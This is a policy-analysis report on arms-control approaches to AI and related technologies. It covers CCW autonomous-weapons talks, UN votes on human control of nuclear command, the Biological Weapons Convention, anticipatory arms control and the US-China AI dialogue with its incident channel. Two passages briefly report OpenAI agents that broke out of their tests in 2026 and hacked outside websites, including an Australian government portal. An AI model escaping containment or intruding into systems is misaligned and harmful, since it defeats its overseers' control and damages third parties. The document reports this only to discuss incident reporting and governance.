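| Measurable odds | Met, and several centres can check them | Not met: scientists can model the effects but not the likelihood | Not met: the panel gave no probability |
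| Low cost | Met for tracking, which agencies already did | Met for the study, but not for acting on it | Met for the panel, but not for slowing development |
| No weapon to give up | Met | Not met | Partly met: the mandate excludes military AI, but the same models can have military uses |

The cost of an expert body explains very little of the opposition to it. Riley complained about the budget only at the end of his speech, and a panel of 21 scientists costs little compared with a nuclear arsenal. Governments worry more about what the findings might oblige them to give up. Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, thought a panel on them unnecessary but supported one on AI. The United States, which has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, led the opposition to the AI panel.

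China is the main exception. It voted for both panels, although it has nuclear weapons and the second-largest share of that computing power, at 15%. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Diaz-Maurin that the nuclear vote let China present itself as more responsible than other nuclear powers, which might ease pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal. Neither panel can inspect anything in China, so voting yes earned it some credit with very little risk.

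Measurable odds let governments set a threshold for action. Astronomers can publish the odds of an asteroid impact, other astronomers can check them with their own telescopes, and a rule agreed years earlier determines the response. An AI threshold would need a similar measurement, but AI companies hold most of the evidence. A government that distrusts American companies, or simply dislikes the result, has no independent way to check it.

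An asteroid that stayed above the threshold would also be harder for diplomats to handle. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes, so deflection can work. But a push that was too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another. Few of the countries on 2024 YR4's possible path could have launched their own mission. For a large asteroid found late, the best option might be a nuclear explosive, which a 1963 treaty forbids most nuclear-armed states from setting off in space. The advisory group could recommend a mission, but no state would have to launch it, pay for it or accept responsibility if it failed.

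## Bringing new technologies into existing arms-control forums

Governments that want rules on a new technology need a forum that can write them, not just an expert panel that can describe the danger. Creating such a forum takes years, so diplomats usually take the technology to an existing treaty or committee, as Sweden did with blinding lasers.

A new technology brought into an existing forum comes under that forum's membership, decision rule and field of law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, exists to limit needless suffering and protect civilians. Delegates there treat autonomous weapons mainly as a humanitarian problem and leave nuclear escalation to other meetings.

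### Autonomous weapons: from expert meetings to a rolling text

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. In 2013 the parties to the convention told their chairperson to hold an informal expert meeting on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts had met three times by 2016, when the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations that follow instructions from their capitals, which makes it much closer to a negotiation than the UN's scientific panels are.

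Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* records that the group's mandate for 2024–26 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let Russia and the United States help draft rules without conceding that the rules would be binding, and it postponed the main disagreement until the drafting was over.

The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. For the March 2026 session he planned to skip the general debate, take comments on each box of text, and then have delegations work on their differences. He urged delegations not to bring new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some participants complained that the draft had lost wording on predictability, traceability and reliability that they had agreed earlier. One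 delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that people could not meaningfully control.

The text gave supporters of a treaty something specific to endorse. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). The peace organisation WILPF (2026) counted more than 70 by the end of the March session, after a group of African states joined the call.

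The parties' annual meeting, which sets the experts' mandate, did very little in between. In 2025 it lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* notes that delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the chair later told the parties that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Getting Russia, the United States and Israel to accept any common text was an achievement, but they had not agreed what kind of instrument the text was for.

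### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

While the experts worked in Geneva, supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the General Assembly. Russia voted against their first resolution in 2023. Its delegate said the text was "aimed at undermining the activities" of the expert group, according to the United Nations record. A second forum can draw attention away from the first, and small missions struggle to staff both. But Russia had reason to prefer Geneva anyway, because it can block any outcome there but not in New York.

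In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In 2025 the First Committee voted 156 to five, with eight abstentions, to ask the parties to the convention to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

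Ministers added to the pressure on 23 September 2026, during the Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored a forum in New York with the ICRC, the UN human rights office and two private groups. According to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that "the time for discussions on where the action is needed is over". Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, came closer to addressing the real obstacle when he called for rules that would also assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests".

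The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled early in the week. Delegates then negotiated until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

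The parties agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She was disappointed that the procedural disputes had prevented any review of how states apply the convention. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

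Nakamitsu's description is fair if the new mandate is compared with the previous one. The experts had been collecting elements of a possible instrument, and now they have to write one by a deadline. But the longer process comes with no commitment, and the opponents kept what mattered most to them, the ability to refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

Autonomous weapons are far more useful to armies than blinding lasers were, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that armed forces are already deploying them in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) blames the lack of progress on the consensus rule, which it says India, Israel, Russia and the United States used to block negotiations. Even if other states adopted a treaty by vote, these four would probably refuse to join it.

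Supporters have two ways around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots points to one of them, Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and more than 70 states had already said they were ready to negotiate. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention in 1980, by consensus. A majority could probably start the negotiation, but one objector might still block the protocol.

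The other option is to move the talks to the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. This would produce a stronger text, but most of the countries that build the weapons would not take part.

### Why existential-risk groups back the talks

Autonomous weapons are not in themselves an existential risk. A large swarm of drones that pick their own targets could kill a great many people, but it would not threaten humanity's survival. CNA notes that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups describe the issue as existential. They are making a strong moral claim that it matters profoundly whether a machine may decide to kill someone.

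The Future of Life Institute nonetheless co-sponsored the September forum. It argues that military AI could escalate conflicts, help terrorists and enable genocide, and that governments must coordinate before such systems escape "meaningful human control". A treaty could also set a useful precedent, because governments that had accepted a legal duty to keep people in charge of drones would find it harder to deny the same duty for more powerful systems.

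This is a reasonable case for supporting the talks, though the benefit is indirect. The convention covers only conventional weapons. The OpenAI agents that broke into company systems in 2026 weren't weapons, so even the strictest treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't have applied to them. Thirteen years of talks on a fairly well-defined class of weapon have not led to a negotiating mandate, so campaigners can't expect the same forum to deal with advanced AI in general.

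### AI in nuclear command

Military AI comes closest to an existential risk in nuclear command. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Problem Analysis and Policy Recommendations* describes four ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Militaries could build AI into the systems that carry warnings and orders. Better AI surveillance could make hidden missiles easier to find, so that their owners no longer trust them to survive a first strike. Attackers could use AI to hack or manipulate an arsenal's controls. AI-generated disinformation could also worsen a crisis.

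Only the first of these has its own General Assembly resolution. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico drafted it in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). All six belong to the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Above all, the Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the weapons' command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.

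The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

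These votes seem inconsistent with what the same governments have said. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024. India told the First Committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

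The scope of the text probably explains part of the gap. A promise about the decision to launch applies to a few people at one moment. Command, control and communications also include early-warning sensors, data links and planning software, much of which is already automated and all of which is secret. A government could sincerely intend that a president will always give the order and still refuse to let the Assembly set terms for the radar network. Yet an error in that network could do the most harm, since a person who has to decide within minutes based on a false warning has only formal control.

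The nuclear powers also object to who is raising the issue. Mennesson and Harjani think the vote entrenched existing concerns about regulating how these states use their weapons. In October 2026 the United States told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

The votes on related subjects suggest that support drops as a text gets closer to nuclear weapons:

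| Subject and request | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI: a report on states' views | First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Autonomous weapons: informal talks in New York | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Military AI: informal exchanges in Geneva | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command: human control | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

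In two votes on the same day in December 2025, about 50 governments were willing to discuss military AI in general but not to demand human control over nuclear systems. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed the general text on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States joined them a year later. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the two 2025 resolutions pioneering efforts to understand the military uses of AI.

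The sponsors have continued to raise the subject since then. Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said in November 2026 that his country wanted humans always to take part in any decision to use weapons of mass destruction, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 parties to the prohibition treaty called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Mennesson and Harjani see the 2025 resolution as valuable mainly for the platform it created for continued discussion, which seems right. Any change to a nuclear command system will have to come from the government that runs it.

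Governments also discuss military AI outside the UN, at a series of summits on its responsible use. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, followed by Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Nairobi is due to host the next in April 2027. The Netherlands and South Korea also brought the subject to the General Assembly by sponsoring the general resolutions on military AI. The summits have drawn many countries into the discussion, but their documents aren't binding and governments can decline to sign them, as the United States and China both did in A Coruña.

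### Biology: a complete ban that nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans biological weapons outright. States may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have equipment for delivering such agents as weapons.

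The ban depends on purpose and names no organisms, so it doesn't go out of date. It covers pathogens designed with AI if they are meant as weapons, and the same goes for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that they could spread through humans, animals and plants. A laboratory that created mirror bacteria out of curiosity would probably not break the convention, although the result could be just as dangerous.

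A ban based on purpose is also very hard to verify. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a few vials are enough to restart a programme after an inspector leaves. The negotiators of the early 1970s included no inspections because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them and the United States thought the ban worth having anyway. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

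Governments tried to fix this between 1995 and 2001 by negotiating a protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a country determined to cheat and could expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence work. Both concerns were serious, but the parties have not resumed full negotiations since.

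The convention's parties have been only slightly better at keeping up with science. The convention requires its review conferences, held roughly every five years, to take new scientific and technological developments into account. In practice, governments and a very small support staff submit papers, delegates discuss them, and the conference adopts only wording that no party objects to. The parties have no permanent scientific body, unlike the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban, whose scientific advisers completed a report on AI in March 2026.

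At the 2022 review conference, the parties agreed by consensus to create a working group. The group was to recommend measures on compliance and verification, scientific advances, transparency, international cooperation and preparedness, according to an American statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Combining these subjects made the mandate acceptable, since many developing countries care most about cooperation and several Western countries care most about compliance. It also slowed the work, because governments could hold back on one subject until they got what they wanted on another.

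In December 2024 the group came close to setting up two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and the other to support cooperation, but could not reach consensus. That same month, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on strengthening and institutionalising the convention without a vote. States were willing to support a stronger convention in New York, where the text created no duties. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that the convention still had no effective verification by the summer of 2026.

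AI-aided design and mirror life have therefore come up under the convention mostly as part of the general heading of scientific advances. The working group's list of topics is broad enough to cover both, though it doesn't name either. AI has received more attention as a possible way to detect violations. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The offer was striking because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol, but software can only analyse the information that governments make available. Supporters of a narrow ban on AI-made bioweapons have looked to the Security Council instead.

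### Anticipatory arms control

In the July/August 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's journal, Shaw, Herzog and Potter, nonproliferation scholars at the James Martin Center, argue that existing forums are too slow for AI. They propose "anticipatory arms control", in which governments would seek restraint before a technology is militarised or becomes hard to limit.

They argue, in part, that restraint becomes much harder once a company has released a model or a nuclear planner has come to rely on one. Companies make many of the important choices, often before regulators understand them. Negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft at the 2026 NPT review, and the need for consensus discourages quick action on anything new. The authors conclude that AI developers, governments and weapons experts each see part of the problem and have no permanent place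 to discuss it together.

Their centre tried to supply one on 8 and 9 April 2026, when it brought more than 100 people from these groups to Pacific Grove, California. Biologists had met at the same site, Asilomar, in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers later published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control and that AI developers must help to govern risks in advance. Several states and leading AI companies have endorsed continuing the process. The next conference is due in April 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute as a partner.

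An obvious objection is that nobody can count or inspect AI as inspectors counted missiles under New START. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and the same model can help a student with chemistry and an officer with targeting. Shaw and colleagues concede much of this, writing that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes rather than "objects that can be counted or banned". They also cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy, both of which are true of AI.

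Shaw and colleagues say the danger depends less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions people let it influence. They propose regulating these things instead, which governments could do without counting models. For example, it would be clear what is required by a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch, or by a rule that a company must test whether a model can help with pathogens before releasing it.

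Even a clear rule can be impossible to check. No nuclear power will show a rival how its command system works, so a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would rest on trust. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent, because it too bans the misuse of a technology with many peaceful uses, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale for nearly two decades. The ban on blinding lasers, which is also unverified, has probably lasted because few armies wanted such weapons, whereas many want AI.

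Counting weapons was not simple even in the first American and Soviet agreements, which limited missile launchers instead of warheads because satellites could see silos and submarines but not the warheads themselves. Governments might use specialised chips and large data centres as a similar substitute for AI, since both are expensive and hard to hide. That would help them monitor the training of the biggest models, but they would learn much less about what an army does with a model once it has a copy.

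The proposal is most convincing where a few companies control a dangerous capability and their own governments can check them. A state doesn't need an adversary's consent to require a domestic laboratory to restrict a model that is too helpful with pathogens. Shaw and colleagues are also right that AI could improve some traditional inspections, for instance by spotting changes at a nuclear site in satellite images, though neither benefit would restrain a rival's military.

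The 1975 meeting is a less encouraging model than its fame suggests. The biologists who attended did much of the relevant research themselves, and the public agencies that funded the field could make their advice a condition of grants. AI companies, by contrast, compete for customers and investors, and armies compete with one another. All of them can easily endorse a principle such as "AI must protect human survival". The organisers' next task is to write at least one rule precise enough for others to tell when a company or a government has broken it.

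## Talks between the major powers

Nuclear-armed governments have done most of their serious bargaining in very small meetings. Two rivals can set up a hotline, warn each other of missile tests and accept limits that apply only to them, without first persuading a hundred other delegations.

Major powers can keep a concession secret when they negotiate directly. In October 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba, partly because President John F. Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy could hardly have made that offer in a UN committee, since he would have seemed to be trading away an ally's protection under threat.

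Talks between the major powers exclude other countries that their decisions could harm. When Washington and Moscow first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each kept enough weapons to ruin much of the world, and the countries that might have starved after a nuclear war had no say. Talks among so few countries also depend heavily on relations between them, so they tend to stop when the danger grows.

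### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Americans used it to explain that their aircraft were flying towards the fighting to help an American ship that Israel had attacked.

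A hotline is more useful if both sides know when to use it. In 1971 the two governments listed the events that each had to report:

- an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon
- unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems
- planned missile launches beyond national territory in the other side's direction

A 1988 agreement added a requirement to give at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range missile launch. None of these arrangements required either side to give up a weapon, which is probably why they have outlasted most of the arms-control treaties.

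Limits on weapons were harder to agree on and keep. New START, in force from 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and in September 2025 he offered to respect the limits for one more year. The offer didn't lead to an agreement, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

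American officials want China included in any replacement agreement. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade and notes that Beijing has resisted nuclear arms talks for years. China has a fair point that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but this argument weakens as its arsenal grows.

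### Five powers, then three

The five nuclear powers have held talks, called the P5 process, since 2009. The best-known result is a statement of 3 January 2022, in which their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said that their weapons were not aimed at one another or at any other state. They accepted no new limits and no means of verifying the claim about targeting, and a crew could retarget a weapon in minutes.

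China wanted to widen the talks. The day after the statement, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that "strategic stability goes beyond nuclear". He proposed that the five also discuss outer space, missile defence and "even AI", according to The Japan Times. This was an early attempt to bring AI into a forum of nuclear powers. It made some sense, because missile defences and AI surveillance can both upset strategic stability. But a longer agenda would also have suited Beijing by shifting attention from China's warheads to technologies in which Beijing considered the United States ahead.

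Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, before the others had taken up the idea. Strategic Foresight Group recorded during the Normandy P5 consultations that the five had split into two groups by August 2022, and that China used its speech at that month's NPT review to condemn the United States. Officials from all five met again in Cairo in June 2023, though only at working level.

On 19 November 2026, the leaders of three of the five, Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump, met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. Three points concerned UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the sentence on nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence in Geneva in November 1985.

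Trump had called for three-way arms-control talks when he met Xi in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026). The leaders announced none in Shenzhen and set no date for the risk dialogue. Putin himself said that the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the declaration as flattery for three leaders who don't want to answer to anyone. That is a little harsh on the fourth point, because a dialogue among these three would be new, although so far they have only mentioned one.

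The declaration didn't cover AI, but Putin told reporters that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from it, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The more substantial AI talks have involved only the United States and China.

### The American-Chinese AI channel, 2024 to September 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides set no date for another round.

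Biden and Xi achieved more that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words, so it was clear what the leaders had agreed. The agreement wasn't binding and didn't cover the warning systems that inform such a decision.

The official AI talks then lapsed for two years. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. Beijing confirmed the plan a few days later, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

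The two presidents also announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", applying an arms-control term to their whole relationship, including trade. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington promoted deals and Beijing promoted a doctrine. The AI agreements that followed have the same ambiguity.

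The first session took place during trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and both governments published the results after the visit.

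ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements, which match closely. Each describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. In official American use, the term covers ordinary AI too. In other discussions of AI, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people, so the name could make the dialogue seem to be about loss of control.

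The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the ministry continued to write "AI".

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, before Putin joined them. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, since most major military actions don't involve nuclear weapons.

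The Chinese account was more general. Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and the foreign ministry didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The ministry did report a promise of greater cooperation on AI and an intention to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status in early December 2026 |
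|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "SI Dialogue", next exchange "by November" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November" | Agreed; one session held in September |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Agreed in principle; no public definition of an incident |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording | Only Washington calls it an agreement |
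| Military use (November) | Humans always involved; no autonomous major actions | AI should stay under human control | Said separately; no joint text |
| Guardrails (November) | At least "minimum guardrails" would be good | Greater cooperation on AI | Said; no content yet |

When reporters asked Trump what the minimum guardrails would be, he said that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions.

The military understanding is more promising, but it has the same problem. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. A human would be "involved" if a general approved a whole campaign and let software choose every target, but also if a person had to approve each strike. Bessent's words fit both cases, so an officer couldn't follow them as a rule.

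The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent, so it would be a mistake to conclude that he made it up. Leaders often agree on more in conversation than their officials will put in writing. But if the two governments remember the conversation differently in a crisis, they have no shared text to consult.

### Which incidents count, and who answers

The most practical part of the September agreement is the incident channel. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests that summer also hacked outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. A quick message through the channel wouldn't prove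 that, but it could slow a decision to retaliate.

Neither government has published a list of incidents like the one from 1971. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the start that nobody knew which events would be serious enough or what notice each side would give. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted, suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as candidates. He also asked who would staff each end of the line.

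A similar list for AI would be harder to write. In 1971 each government controlled its own missiles and could detect a launch with its own instruments. If AI agents escaped, the private company running them would probably be the first to know, and it might not find out for weeks. It would then have to tell its government, which would have to decide whether to reveal an embarrassing weakness to a rival. The channel therefore cannot work until companies are required to report escapes to their own governments. A sensible start would be to cover only agents that enter the other country's systems, because silence about those is most likely to look like guilt.

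Diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 talks in Geneva. After the May summit, Fudan University expected the switch to trade teams to bring the talks closer to export controls and the governance of models. It gave a good practical reason for the switch: the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. The drawback is that AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, and a negotiator may be tempted to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Bessent's Treasury was one of the agencies that helped draft the chip restrictions announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

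The planned subjects are much closer to security than to trade. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added the testing of advanced models before release in a speech on 10 November. Treasury officials know very little about pathogens or missile warning, so they will need to bring other departments with them.

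The two militaries have separate crisis talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) records a meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November on crisis communications, and one in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Beijing had announced in September that the militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises, but it was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. If an AI system interfered with a warship, it is unclear whether the first call should go through the militaries or the Treasury.

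It is also uncertain whether the second AI session took place, as no public report of it meeting had appeared by early December. A Taiwanese report in United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and placed the session under the trade talks. A caption on legal scholar Gilad Abiri's 24 November commentary in Caixin still described the session as due that month.

The governments may have met quietly, or the Americans may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) read the White House announcement that way in September. Trump and Xi have another chance on 14 and 15 December, when Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

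A missed meeting would matter more than usual in these talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before anything goes wrong. Officials who have never spoken will find it very hard to judge each other's honesty during a crisis.

### What unofficial talks can add

Track-two dialogues let experts test an idea before their governments have a position on it. The best-documented success is probably the limit on missile defences. In January 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper at a Pugwash conference in India, one of a series that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

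The Soviet scientists and their government disagreed at first. As late as June 1967, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. But the scientists continued to meet, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and some influential Soviet members changed their minds and made the argument at home. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited each to two missile-defence sites.

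Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of these contacts, gives the scientists substantial credit. Moscow had other reasons for restraint too, since Soviet missile defences worked badly and it wanted to stop an American programme that might have worked better. The meetings gave Soviet experts a case for restraint that they could present as their own, which an American ambassador could not have done.

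The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have spent some of that time discussing what basic terms mean. The official talks need this work too, because the US and Chinese governments don't use the same name for the technology. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre involved, wrote in September that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

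It is harder to show that the dialogue led to the Lima statement or the incident channel, because officials had their own reasons for wanting both. Participants in unofficial talks can offer the two governments a draft definition of "incident", but only the governments can adopt it.

### Why Trump won't slow down, and what China wants

Trump accepted the incident channel but refused anything that would slow American development. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"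 for AI* (2026). Bessent makes the related argument that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

These are decent reasons not to share the technology, but weaker reasons not to slow down, because a country that really is a year ahead could spend a few months on safety and still lead. The better argument for Trump's position is that nobody can yet check whether China would slow down too, and the United States could lose a lead that took years to build if it paused alone. That is a reason to work on verification, which neither government has put on the published agenda.

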